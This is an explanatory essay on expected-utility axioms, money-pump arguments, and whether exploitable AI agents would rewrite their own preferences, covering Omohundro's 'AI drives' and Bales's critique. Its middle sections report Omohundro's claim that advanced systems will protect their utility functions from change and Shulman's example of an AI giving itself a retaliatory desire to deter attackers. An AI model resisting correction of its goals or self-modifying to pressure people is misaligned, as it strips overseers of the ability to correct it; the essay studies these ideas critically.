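# Would an exploitable agent repair its own preferences?

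## Preferences, the expected-utility axioms and the money pump

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a firm, a state or a computer program. The theory places a few conditions, called axioms, on the agent's preferences. One way to defend the axioms is with a money-pump argument, in which an agent whose preferences violate an axiom makes a series of trades that leaves it poorer, even though it wanted each trade at the time. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, predicted from arguments of this kind that a capable agent that could modify itself would notice such losses and rewrite its preferences until they satisfied the axioms. Whether that follows depends partly on what the axioms require and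 on how much a money pump shows about an agent that violates them.

### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

A preference is a disposition to choose. An agent that prefers A to B would take A if someone offered it both. An agent that ranks the two as exactly equal is indifferent between them.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, treated preferences as dispositions that an agent has over a period of time, and particular choices as evidence for them. They did so because three choices necessarily happen at three different moments. If someone takes A over B, then B over C, then C over A, we can't tell from the choices alone whether their preferences are inconsistent or they changed their mind before the last choice.

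Scholars disagree about what lies behind the disposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers think that a preference is a judgement that one option is better than another, and that this judgement explains the choice. Many economists equate the preference with the choice itself.

Most choices have uncertain results, and decision theorists model these as lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities adding up to one. A utility function u gives every outcome a number. To get the expected utility of a lottery L, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

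EU(L) = p₁ × u(O₁) + p₂ × u(O₂) + …

The numbers come from the agent's own preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can set the utility of Cardiff at 1 and that of Amsterdam at 0. To place Bangkok between them, we offer the traveller a ticket that leads either to Cardiff or to Amsterdam, and vary the odds until the traveller is indifferent between the ticket and a certain trip to Bangkok. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 75%, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, so Bangkok also has a utility of 0.75.

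That figure also determines other choices. The traveller should keep Bangkok if offered a ticket with a 60% chance of Cardiff, which is worth 0.6, but swap if the chance is 90%, which makes the ticket worth 0.9. The end points of the scale are arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok gets 4 and the 60% ticket gets 3.4, so the traveller should still keep Bangkok.

### The four axioms

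This procedure works only if the traveller's preferences satisfy four axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends these axioms in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which is also the source of the everyday examples below of people violating them.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other. Someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange violates this axiom, but someone who is indifferent between them does not. Adding a small bonus, such as a coin, to the apple can distinguish the two cases: an indifferent person will now take the apple, while a person who cannot compare the fruits may still be unable to choose.

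*Transitivity* requires that if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it finds X at least as good as Z. A coffee drinker who cares only about taste could violate this. Suppose the drinker is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because they can't taste the difference, but can tell one lump from three and prefers three.

The *independence* axiom requires an agent that prefers X to Y to keep that preference when the same chance of a third outcome is mixed into both. Many people would take $1 million for certain over an even chance of $3 million, but would take a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into each, so the two choices together break the axiom.

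*Continuity* requires that if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers some lottery between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other lottery between X and Z. A person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, violates this axiom if they refuse every gamble that risks death for the second bar, however small the risk.

Each of the four axioms can be disputed. Completeness holds automatically if preference just is choice, since an agent faced with two options ends up with one of them. If preference is a judgement, many philosophers deny that rationality requires a judgement about every pair. People who violate Independence in the way just described often stand by both choices, because choosing differently in the first case would mean giving up a certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply to the candy-bar refusal, which is that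 the same people will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note, even though crossing carries a small chance of death. The Encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) groups the wider objections to expected utility theory under infinite value, goods that nobody can measure against each other, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

### What a representation theorem proves

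In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences over all the lotteries that can be built from a finite set of outcomes. An agent's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with the traveller's two scales. Results like this are called representation theorems because the numbers represent the preferences.

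An agent that satisfies the axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. No utility function u fits an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because that would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), making u(A) greater than itself.

The theorem does not establish whether any actual agent satisfies the axioms or would come to satisfy them. It also does not specify how an agent arrives at its choices. An agent might follow habits that happen to produce consistent choices without using utilities at all, and an agent that does calculate expected utilities can break the axioms by making arithmetic errors. Completeness does not require a stored list of rankings either. Gustafsson compares the agent to a pocket calculator, which does not store every possible sum and needs only a procedure for working out each one on request.

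Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems can neither explain what utilities are nor justify the rule that agents should maximise expected utility. Even philosophers who give the theorems a larger role need a separate argument that agents should satisfy the axioms, and money pumps are supposed to provide it.

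The theorem's axioms apply to every lottery over the possible outcomes, and two outcomes are enough to form infinitely many lotteries, one for each probability. Satisfying the axioms over every option an agent could face (global coherence) therefore requires much more than consistency among the options it has met so far.

### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This preference cycle violates Transitivity, which requires an agent with the first two preferences to find A at least as good as C.

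Sensible-looking habits can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent compares flats two at a time and prefers whichever is better on at least two of three criteria: rent, size and location. Flat A is cheaper and larger than B, B is cheaper and better located than C, and C is larger and better located than A. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gustafsson mentions a pattern of this kind as one of several sources of cycles, which also include majority voting and differences too small to notice.

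Now let the agent start with A and 100 units of money, and let someone make it three offers.

| Offer | Why the agent accepts | It then holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | A | 100 |
| C in exchange for A | It prefers C to A | C | 100 |
| B in exchange for C | It prefers B to C | B | 100 |
| A in exchange for B, for a fee of 1 | It prefers A to B by more than 1 | A | 99 |

After one round, the agent has what it began with, minus 1. Its preferences haven't changed, so the same three offers will work again. Ten rounds take thirty trades and leave it with A and 90.

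The story depends on some assumptions. The fee has to be smaller than the margin by which the agent prefers A to B. Gustafsson defends the general principle that whoever strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, and so would give up at least a little to get it. The fee need not be money, but it must be something the agent cares about, because otherwise the agent loses nothing by its own standards when it pays. The agent's preferences also have to hold steady over ten rounds as it gets poorer. In the last round it must still prefer A with 90 to B with 91, and an agent that becomes more careful as its money runs down might stop earlier. The agent must also judge each offer as if no other would follow. An agent that foresaw the later offers would turn some of these trades down.

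The first published example of a money pump is in the 1955 paper, where Davidson and colleagues credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. A university department head offers Mr. S. a choice of full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. values one step in rank more than $500, but he values $1,000 more than two steps. He therefore prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The department head takes a bribe to raise him from assistant to associate, and another $25 to make him a full professor. The department head then points out that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor, and offers to arrange that too.

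The paper used the bribes as an illustration. Its main objection was that Mr. S. has no rational choice available. On the paper's account, a rational choice picks an option to which the chooser prefers no other, but whichever post Mr. S. takes, he would rather have one of the others. Gustafsson doubts that the 1955 paper was meant to show a sure loss at all, and he traces the name "money pump" to a 1965 publication by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

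### Vulnerability, exploitation and three responses

An agent is vulnerable if, given its preferences and its way of choosing, some possible series of offers would lead it to a sure loss. It is exploited if that loss actually happens. An agent with the cycle is vulnerable, but it may never be offered C for A, in which case it keeps A and all of its money. A tenant with the cycle over three flats who hears of vacancies in an unlucky order can pay for one move after another until he is back at his old address, even if no one is trying to swindle him.

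Gustafsson holds that whether preferences are rational cannot depend on which situations an agent happens to face, so a merely possible money pump counts against them as much as an actual one. He explicitly does not assume that such situations are likely, or that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. This lets him set aside the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's objection that an agent may think it will probably never meet the series of offers that would exploit it. He also constructs more elaborate money pumps against preferences that violate Completeness or Independence. For violations of Continuity, he constructs only something close to a money pump, in which the exploiter must accept a tiny risk of having to hand something over.

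This is coherent as an argument about rationality. But Pettigrew's objection applies again when the argument is used to predict that an agent will change itself, because an agent deciding whether to work on its own preferences has good reason to consider how often the offers come and how much they cost.

The agent also has more than one way to respond. One is toleration, which means doing nothing and accepting the occasional loss. In the example, the agent loses 1 per round, or 1 a year if the offers come once a year.

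The agent can instead adopt a blocking rule, a rule of choice that prevents the loss without changing its preferences. One such rule would be never to pay for something it has already given up. The agent would then trade A for C and C for B as before, but refuse the third offer. It ends with B and 100, having paid nothing, though it likes B less than the A it started with.

Repair means changing the preferences themselves so that they satisfy the axioms. Reversing any one of the three preferences in this cycle restores Transitivity. If the agent comes to prefer A to C, its order is A, B, C, and it turns down the first trade. If it comes to prefer B to A, its order is B, C, A, and it stops at B after two trades. If it comes to prefer C to B, its order is C, A, B, and it stops at C after one trade. All three repairs end the losses, but each makes a different option the agent's favourite. The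 axioms give no reason to pick one repair over another.

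## The argument that an exploitable agent will rewrite its own preferences

Steve Omohundro developed his prediction in papers and talks in 2007 and 2008, when he ran Self-Aware Systems, a company working on self-improving software. He claimed in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) that self-improvement leads systems to converge on one design, which he took from von Neumann's work on economics. He listed this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) among several "drives", meaning tendencies that an advanced AI system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them.

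Omohundro uses "self-improving system" to mean one that understands its own behaviour and can change itself to do better. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, specified this more fully. Such a system has formal models of its own program, its programming language, the logic it reasons with and its hardware. It can watch itself run, reason about possible changes and alter any part of itself. He said that no such system existed yet, but that he knew of at least five groups trying to build one. He expected any sufficiently powerful AI to become self-improving, because an improvement makes all of its later actions more effective, whatever its goal is.

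### From axioms to costs

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, saw a difficulty in applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to machines, because an AI system may come about in some complicated way and there is little reason to think it will obey a particular list of axioms. He thought it more convincing to show that a system loses something by disobeying them. Everything a system does uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). He defined a vulnerability as something that uses up these resources with no benefit from the system's own perspective.

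His example is a driver who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley. Like the tenant with the three flats, he ends up back where he started. He has used up fuel and time, which leaves him worse off if we assume he doesn't enjoy driving. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, makes the same point with Memphis, New York and Chicago.

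Circular preferences are the simplest case, but Omohundro thought that vulnerabilities involving uncertainty were much more important, because most real decisions are made under uncertainty. Suppose an agent gives each of the two horses in a race a 60% chance of winning. It will then pay 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the first horse wins, and 60 pence for a similar ticket on the second. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets takes £1.20 and pays out £1 whichever horse wins. Omohundro calls such deals "Dutch bets". According to the theorem he relies on, an agent with no vulnerabilities of these kinds must behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

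Omohundro also told the Singularity Summit about a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. This is a weak example of flawed preferences, because the bird seems to have had a consistent preference for chasing off rivals and a false belief about where one was. The loss Omohundro mentions is that the bird wasn't producing more offspring, which is a loss by the standard of natural selection but not obviously by the bird's own. The story better illustrates what he says next about evolution.

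### Repair after a loss and repair in advance

If the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, the males that ignored them would have left more young, and the habit would have died out. Evolution removes a weakness only if something in the environment is already exploiting it. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro described markets the same way. Adversaries have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take its money, which pushes the agent to become more rational. But this pressure affects only the behaviour that competitors are exploiting at the time.

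He expected a self-improving system to go further by examining its own structure and considering all possible vulnerabilities, including those nobody had yet exploited. It would have an incentive to eliminate every one, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". He said the limit of this process is a rational economic agent.

An agent can repair its preferences by two routes. On the reactive route, it suffers a loss, notices it, and changes the preferences responsible. On the anticipatory route, it inspects its preferences, sees that they could lead to a loss, and changes them before any loss happens. The reactive driver gets back to Palo Alto, looks at the fuel gauge, and stops preferring Palo Alto to Berkeley. The anticipatory driver notices the circle while still at home with the map. Natural selection resembles the reactive route, except that the individual bird never changes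 its preferences and is instead replaced by other birds.

The reactive and anticipatory routes may leave the agent with quite different preferences. The reactive driver might also have cyclic preferences over restaurants or job offers, and wasting an afternoon on the road gives him no particular reason to look for them. Losses alone are unlikely to make all of an agent's preferences coherent, so Omohundro's conclusion depends mostly on the anticipatory route.

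### What the proviso concedes

The condition about resources limits the prediction considerably. In the Stanford talk, Omohundro said that a system must divide its resources between running its program and thinking about how to run it better. Deciding how much to think also takes thought, and so does deciding how much thought to give that decision. He said this regress ends because at some point acting has a higher expected utility than further thinking.

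The same reasoning applies to a search for vulnerabilities. A system should stop searching once another hour of search is worth less to it than an hour of other work, which may be before it has found them all. Omohundro wrote in the slides for *Minds Making Minds* (Self-Aware Systems, 2011) that full rationality takes too many resources, so real systems often have to be irrational, although not arbitrarily so. This fits the proviso better than it fits the prediction that systems will converge on expected-utility maximisation.

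An agent with a preference cycle also can't use expected utility to decide when to stop thinking about the options in the cycle, because no utility function fits its preferences. It would have to use some other measure, such as how much money or energy it could lose.

### The inference in seven premises

Omohundro did not set out his argument as a numbered list, but it seems to need all of the following:

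1. The agent is vulnerable.
2. A loss is likely enough, and large enough, to matter.
3. The agent detects the loss, or the flaw that would produce it.
4. The agent traces the loss to its own preferences.
5. By its present standards, the agent judges repair to be better than tolerating the losses or adopting a blocking rule.
6. The agent can change its preferences safely, without damaging anything else it cares about.
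7. The changes end in expected-utility maximisation and not in something weaker.

The two routes make different demands on some of these premises.

| Premise | Reactive route | Anticipatory route |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is vulnerable | Needed | Needed |
| Loss is likely | The loss has to happen | The agent has to expect enough loss to justify the work |
| The agent detects the problem | It has to notice the loss | It has to find the flaw by inspection |
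| The agent traces the loss to its preferences | Needed | Replaced: the agent starts from its preferences and has to see that they could cause a loss |
| The agent judges repair to be better | Needed | Needed |
| The agent can make the change safely | Needed | Needed |
| The end point is expected-utility maximisation | Losses have to expose every inconsistency | Inspection has to reach every inconsistency |

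In his talks, Omohundro supports some of these premises much better than others. He says very little about how an agent would trace a loss to its preferences, which matters a lot on the reactive route. Money lost through inconsistency looks the same in the accounts as money lost through bad luck. A driver who comes home with an empty tank could blame the price of fuel or the friend who suggested the trip, and the agent that bought both racing tickets could decide that the bookmaker had cheated.

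The anticipatory route requires the agent to be able to read its own preferences. Omohundro accepted in the 2008 talk that designers may at first encode a system's goals implicitly in an algorithm, but he expected the system to make them explicit. Its future versions will also modify themselves, and it wants those changes to serve its present goals, so it has a reason to state the goals clearly. This is plausible for a system whose goals are consistent but badly documented. But if its preferences form a cycle, an accurate statement of them will contain the cycle too. The system could then see the problem, but it would still have to decide which preference to give up.

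The premise about safety is harder for Omohundro to defend, because another part of his argument counts against it. He called self-modification a very sensitive action, because a change that subtly altered a system's goals might make it behave badly, from its current perspective, for the rest of its existence. He concluded that systems will protect their utility functions from change. But the reasoning seems to apply to any preference the agent now has, including one that belongs to a cycle. If the driver stops preferring Palo Alto to Berkeley, he will stay in Berkeley, which he would now rather leave.

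Omohundro allowed for exceptions. One, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is a system that gives itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and then reveals this desire to deter attackers. Such a system changes its preferences because the change serves the ones it already has. Repair would also have to serve the agent's existing preferences, and Bales, whose paper comes next, doubts that an AI with cyclic preferences would gain by building a successor without them.

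### Pressure from developers instead of self-modification

Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, examines a version of the argument in which the agent need not rewrite itself. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI systems at least roughly comparable to humans across creative, scientific, economic, political and military tasks. The argument has three premises:

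- Exploitability: a money-pump argument supports each of the four axioms.
- Avoidance: AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that AGI will behave as if it were maximising expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

The case for Avoidance is based on the effort developers put into making AI systems competent. AI itself will probably help, for instance by generating training data. More capable systems also stay in use and attract money, while less capable ones disappear. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, all of this should make systems less exploitable.

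In a footnote, Bales notes that early work, including Omohundro's, often relied on self-modification instead. The idea was that AI systems are made of code, so they can change themselves more easily than people can, and that they would typically have an incentive to do so to avoid exploitation. Bales finds it unclear whether we should expect this, so he focuses on development pressure. He gives no further argument in the footnote, so he sets Omohundro's argument aside without refuting it.

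Development pressure avoids several of the difficulties with the seven premises. The system doesn't have to detect its own flaw, trace a loss to its preferences or approve of the change, because developers and market selection change it from outside. They don't need to understand the flaw, as long as systems that have it perform worse. But the flaw must affect performance somewhere that developers or customers can see. Like evolution, this pressure may leave inconsistencies that never cause a visible loss. Bales suggests that systems may come close to maximising expected utility mainly in environments similar to the ones they trained in.

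Bales rejects all three premises. Exploitability fails, or at least lacks support, because the only money pump for Continuity is the near money pump that Gustafsson constructs. An agent that refuses any chance of a disaster will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, or even a 0.01% risk. That may be a poor use of a penny, but the agent gets a little safety in return each time, so it never suffers a guaranteed loss. Bales thinks the argument could survive this if its defenders dropped Continuity and used a weaker formal model, or kept the axiom as a simplifying assumption. This is a bigger problem for Omohundro's inference, because an agent that repairs only what exposes it to sure losses could keep violating Continuity, and would then not become an expected-utility maximiser.

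Bales thinks Avoidance fails because full immunity to exploitation probably isn't worth what it would take to achieve. But he accepts that investing heavily in a system's competence will plausibly make it less exploitable than it would otherwise be.

His objection to Informativeness is that any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility if we choose the utilities to fit. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. It looks like the victim of a money pump, but it might value a banana at the second moment more than an apple at the first, and likewise for the later swaps, in which case each payment bought something it wanted. So we can't infer anything about a system's behaviour from the fact that it maximises expected utility unless we limit what its utility function could be.

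This also affects the premise that the agent is vulnerable. An agent that really values the fruit differently at each moment has lost nothing by its own standards, so it has nothing to repair. We can count the three pennies as a loss only if we have a reason to treat the apple at the end as the same outcome as the apple at the beginning.

### Weaker conclusions

After these objections, Bales is left with the more modest claim that pressure will push AGI towards approximating an unexploitable agent, especially in situations that it is likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk.

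Two other writers on AI hold weaker versions of the conclusion. Bales credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with developing the argument after Omohundro, but warns that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced than the three-premise version. Bales cites Yudkowsky's 2015 work in connection with the idea that an AGI might be immune only to the kinds of exploitation humans are capable of, and so would behave as if maximising expected utility in most of its dealings with people. On this view, coherence is partly an appearance that depends on the observer, just as a weak chess player usually can't find mistakes in a grandmaster's game that a stronger player might.

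In 2021, Katja Grace interpreted the conclusion as a claim about a force acting on agents. Incoherent preferences leave an agent worse off by its own standards, which gives it some reason to become more coherent. This force could exist even if the agent never becomes fully coherent, because other considerations can outweigh it.

Neither version requires the agent to repair its preferences. An agent could seem coherent to every human who deals with it because a blocking rule stops it from accepting the trades that would expose its preference cycle. Pressure to avoid losses could lead an agent to adopt such a rule and leave the cycle unchanged.

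## When an exploitable preference leads to a real loss

Omohundro's inference holds only if a vulnerable agent loses something, or at least expects to. In the A, B, C money pump, the agent lost 1 per round because it judged each offer as if no other would follow. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that nobody has to trade this way. A person who sees where the offers are heading can refuse one and stop the pump.

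### How foresight stops the simple pump

Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, made this objection precise with backward induction, in which an agent works out what it would choose at each later step and then decides what to do now. Suppose the agent knows the trader will make the same three offers as before (C, then B, then A for a fee of 1), and that refusing any of them ends the trading.

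The agent reasons backward from the last trade. If it held B, it would pay 1 to get A, because it prefers A with 99 to B with 100. So if it held C, it would know that accepting B means finishing with A and 99. It prefers C with 100 to that, so it would refuse B. Accepting C at the start therefore means keeping C, which it prefers to A, so it trades A for C and stops there, having paid nothing.

Rabinowicz showed that the same holds for longer cycles and more rounds, as long as a refusal ends the trading. An agent that correctly predicts its own choices makes the first trade only if it prefers the final outcome to what it already has, so it never ends up with something it likes less.

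An agent that knows what offers are coming can still lose money if it doesn't predict its own choices. Gustafsson describes a "naive" chooser that aims for an acceptable outcome among all the possible ones, without asking whether it will stick to the plan. It rules out A with 99, since A with 100 is better, but it may aim for B. Once it has B, it can no longer keep A for free, and it pays the 1 after all.

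Philosophers usually assume that the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance. Rabinowicz assumes this because anyone can lose to a better-informed opponent, so such a loss wouldn't show that the agent's preferences are irrational. The assumption is fair in an argument about rationality, but it leaves out many situations in which an agent might really lose money, because traders don't normally announce their plans. An agent that loses through ignorance may also be able to protect itself by finding out which offers are coming, without changing its preferences.

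### Pumps that survive foresight

Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that foresight protects an agent with cyclic preferences, but in 1997 he found a money pump that works even against an agent with foresight. The trader makes exactly three offers, repeating any offer that the agent refuses.

The agent will accept whatever the trader offers last, because nothing comes after it. Working backwards, it finds it will accept the middle offer too. So when the trader first offers C for A, the agent knows it will make two more trades whatever it does now. If it refuses, it will later take C and then B, finishing with B and 100. If it accepts, it will make all three trades and finish with A and 99. It prefers A with 99, so it accepts, and ends up having paid 1 to get back the A it started with.

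A standard objection to backward induction is that it requires agents to trust their later choices even in situations they could reach only by choosing irrationally. Dougherty points out in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that Rabinowicz's pump is open to this objection. If the agent refused the opening offer, it would have evidence that it doesn't always choose rationally, and it would still have two choices to make. It might then doubt that it would take C and then B, but its reason for accepting the opening offer depends on predicting that it would.

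Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by asking for the payment at the start. In their "Upfront Money Pump", the trader announces three offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

```
Agent holds A and 100
|
|-- pays 1 to keep A ............ ends with A and 99
|
'-- refuses to pay
    |
    |-- swaps A for B ........... ends with B and 100
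    |
    '-- refuses B
        |
        |-- swaps A for C ....... ends with C and 100
        |
        '-- refuses C ........... ends with A and 100
```

At the bottom of the tree, the agent would swap A for C, because it prefers C. So when the trader offers B, the agent is really choosing between B and C, and it takes B. At the top, it is really choosing between A with 99 and B with 100, and it prefers A with 99. It therefore pays the trader 1, although it could have kept A and all its money by refusing three times.

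Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the trading, so the argument only has to assume that the agent trusts itself in situations it could reach by choosing rationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show this with a proof by contradiction. Suppose it were rational to refuse to pay. The agent would then still trust itself when the trader offered B. If it were also rational to refuse B, the agent would expect to take C after refusing. But it prefers B to C, so refusing B can't be rational, and the agent would take B. Since it prefers A with 99 to B with 100, refusing to pay wasn't rational either.

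The agent pays to protect itself from its own later choices. Gustafsson considers the reply that the agent can't keep A for free, because it can't make its later self refuse C. He agrees that paying seems rational given the agent's preferences, but answers that the agent is in this position only because those preferences form a cycle. An agent that could stick to a plan even against its later preferences, which is called resolute choice, could refuse all three offers.

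The loss can be as large as we like if the agent's preferences hold at every level of wealth. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a series of offers that opens with A at a price of $1,000,000.02, then B at $1,000,000.01, then C at $1,000,000.00, and so on down to C for one cent. Backward induction tells the agent to accept the opening offer. But the series has about 100 million offers, and the agent has to believe that the trader would make every one. It also has to keep the same cyclic preferences when it is a million dollars poorer. The small version of the pump is much more plausible.

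Dougherty's pump doesn't use backward induction. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. The trader offers a unit of C for a unit of A, then a unit of B for a unit of C, then a unit of A for a unit of B and a small fee. An agent that makes all three trades ends up with the goods it started with, minus the fee. Even an agent that foresees this can still want to make the first trade. If it expects to accept the later offers, refusing now would leave it with two units of A and one of B, while accepting would leave it with one of each good. Accepting therefore gives it a C in place of an A, which it prefers. Accepting is also better for any other combination of later choices, and the same reasoning applies to each of the other trades.

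This argument requires the agent to rank single units of the goods the same way however many it has, so it works for pints of ice cream (Dougherty's example) but not for flats or job offers. It also requires that accepting one trade doesn't affect whether the agent accepts another. If refusing once would lead the agent to refuse every time, it should refuse at the start. Dougherty thinks it is enough to assume that choices don't change the agent's preferences and that the agent chooses based only on those preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree, because one choice could still make the agent less rational later.

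### How the four axioms compare

The pumps so far work against preference cycles. Transitivity also rules out milder patterns, such as that of the coffee drinker who can taste only the difference between one lump of sugar and three, and prefers three. Gustafsson turns this into a cycle with gambles. Suppose a draw has three possible results, red, white and blue, and each gamble gives the drinker a different number of lumps for each:

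| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The drinker should prefer the first gamble to the second, because they are equally good on red and white and the first is better on blue. For similar reasons, the drinker should prefer the second to the third and the third to the first. This reasoning assumes that the drinker prefers one gamble to another if it is at least as good on every result and better on one. The Upfront Money Pump then applies to the gambles.

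Violating Independence also exposes an agent to a sure loss. The people in the earlier example take $1 million over a coin toss for $3 million, but switch when a one-in-three chance of nothing is mixed into both options. Suppose one of them holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of winning that coin toss, and so a one-in-three chance of $3 million overall. In Gustafsson's pump, a trader offers to go away for a small fee. If the holder refuses to pay and the ticket wins, the trader will offer $1 million in place of the toss.

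The holder knows that they would take the certain million, so refusing to pay the fee would turn their ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They like that less than their current ticket minus the fee, so they pay, although they could have kept the same ticket for free by turning down both offers. This pump doesn't require the agent to satisfy Completeness or Transitivity. Gustafsson needs both for a different violation, in which the agent prefers X to Y but becomes indifferent when a chance of some third outcome is mixed into each.

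The case against incomplete preferences needs more assumptions. The agent that can't compare an apple with an orange, even when one of them comes with a small fee, might swap its apple for an orange and then pay the fee to swap the orange for an apple. It would then have paid for what it already had. But its preferences don't force it to make either swap. It may well stop at the orange, in which case the trader has only exchanged one fruit for another.

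Gustafsson constructs a pump that does force the payment. The agent has an apple, and the trader makes up to four offers, stopping if the agent accepts one: keep the apple for a fee of 1, keep the apple for a fee of 2, take an orange for free, or take an orange for a fee of 1. At the fourth offer, the agent might accept or refuse, because it can't compare the apple with an orange and a fee of 1. A cautious agent would therefore take the free orange at the third offer, because refusing might leave it with an orange and a fee, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the free orange. At the second offer, it might either pay 2 to keep the apple or refuse and then take the free orange. So it pays 1 at the first offer, because refusing might lead it to pay 2 and can't lead to anything it prefers to keeping the apple for 1.

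This argument depends on a rule of caution and on the assumption that only what lies ahead should guide each choice. An agent that used its memory of refused offers would reject that assumption. Bales notes that Elliott Thornley has argued that no such argument for Completeness works for AI. Bales suspects that one does work if the aim is only to model behaviour.

Violations of Continuity lead only to what Bales calls quasi-exploitation. The person who won't accept any risk of death for a second candy bar is an example. They prefer two bars minus a penny to one bar, and one bar to two bars with any chance of death. So they prefer two bars minus a penny to two bars with any chance of death, and will pay the penny to avoid that chance, however small it is.

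An expected-utility maximiser who would pay at most £1 to remove a 1% risk would pay only about a penny to remove a 0.01% risk, and less for smaller ones. The candy-bar person's payment doesn't shrink with the risk, but a trader who wants another penny has to find another risk to sell them. Gustafsson still counts this against the preferences, because the trader collects a fixed sum with almost no chance of having to give anything up. He concedes that the principle behind this objection may be less plausible than the one against paying for nothing.

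Bales also doubts that quasi-exploitable preferences would be easy to take advantage of. He imagines an AI system that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and an adversary who promises it infinite value for £100. The system would still have to assess whether the adversary was lying and whether there was a better use for the £100.

| Violation | What it exposes the agent to | What the argument assumes |
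|---|---|---|
| Preference cycle | A sure loss, even with foresight | The agent knows the offers, and only what lies ahead guides its choices |
| Other violations of Transitivity | A sure loss, by way of a cycle | The same, plus Completeness and a dominance principle for gambles |
| Independence | A sure loss, even with foresight | The same as for a cycle, plus Completeness, Transitivity and a dominance principle for the milder violations |
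| Completeness | A possible loss, or a sure loss if the agent is cautious | The same as for a cycle, plus the rule of caution |
| Continuity | A fixed payment to avoid an arbitrarily small risk | No sure loss follows |

### What an exploiter needs

In practice, an agent usually loses money to a money pump only if someone makes the offers, and Bales argues that making them is harder than it seems.

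An exploiter needs to know the agent's preferences in some detail. Suppose a trader knows that the agent's preferences cycle over A, B and C but gets the direction wrong, and so announces C before B in the Upfront Money Pump. The agent would keep A if the trader offered B last, so it would accept C when offered it. It prefers C with 100 to A with 99, so it refuses to pay at the start. The trader gets no fee and has to hand over C.

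The exploiter also needs access to the goods. Bales gives the example of an AI system whose preferences about a rare mineral are exploitable, but only by someone with access to the mineral. In the Upfront Money Pump, the trader never has to deliver B or C if the plan works, but the agent pays only because it believes the trader would deliver them.

The loss also depends on the trader's access to the agent. A trader collects only one fee from each run of the Upfront Money Pump, so it has to return to collect more. Rabinowicz's persistent trader has to be able to repeat an offer after the agent refuses it. If the agent can leave after refusing once, foresight protects it, as it did in the simple pump.

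Bales adds that someone must want to take advantage of the agent. That person need not bear the agent ill will. Dougherty suggests that his ice-cream seller could be a kindly old man who wants everyone to have the flavour they prefer, and who lets customers decide how small a fee to pay. But in most cases, someone has to think the scheme is worth the effort.

A would-be exploiter must also have no easier way to get what it wants. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more about the stock market than the people they trade with, and states threaten military action. All of these methods work against agents with perfectly consistent preferences. If an adversary could deceive an AI system, it would have little reason to work out the system's preferences and acquire the goods needed to exploit them. Bales leaves open whether exploitation between AI systems might be different, for instance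 if an adversary could read the other system's source code.

Bales finds some evidence that vulnerability can be harmless in company boards that decide by majority vote. Such a board can have cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are transitive, for the same reason as the agent that compared flats on three criteria. Companies face strong commercial pressure, yet many still use majority votes. Bales infers that the vulnerability rarely causes serious trouble or that voting has benefits that outweigh it. He calls this evidence suggestive rather than decisive, and it is limited because he does not measure what boards lose.

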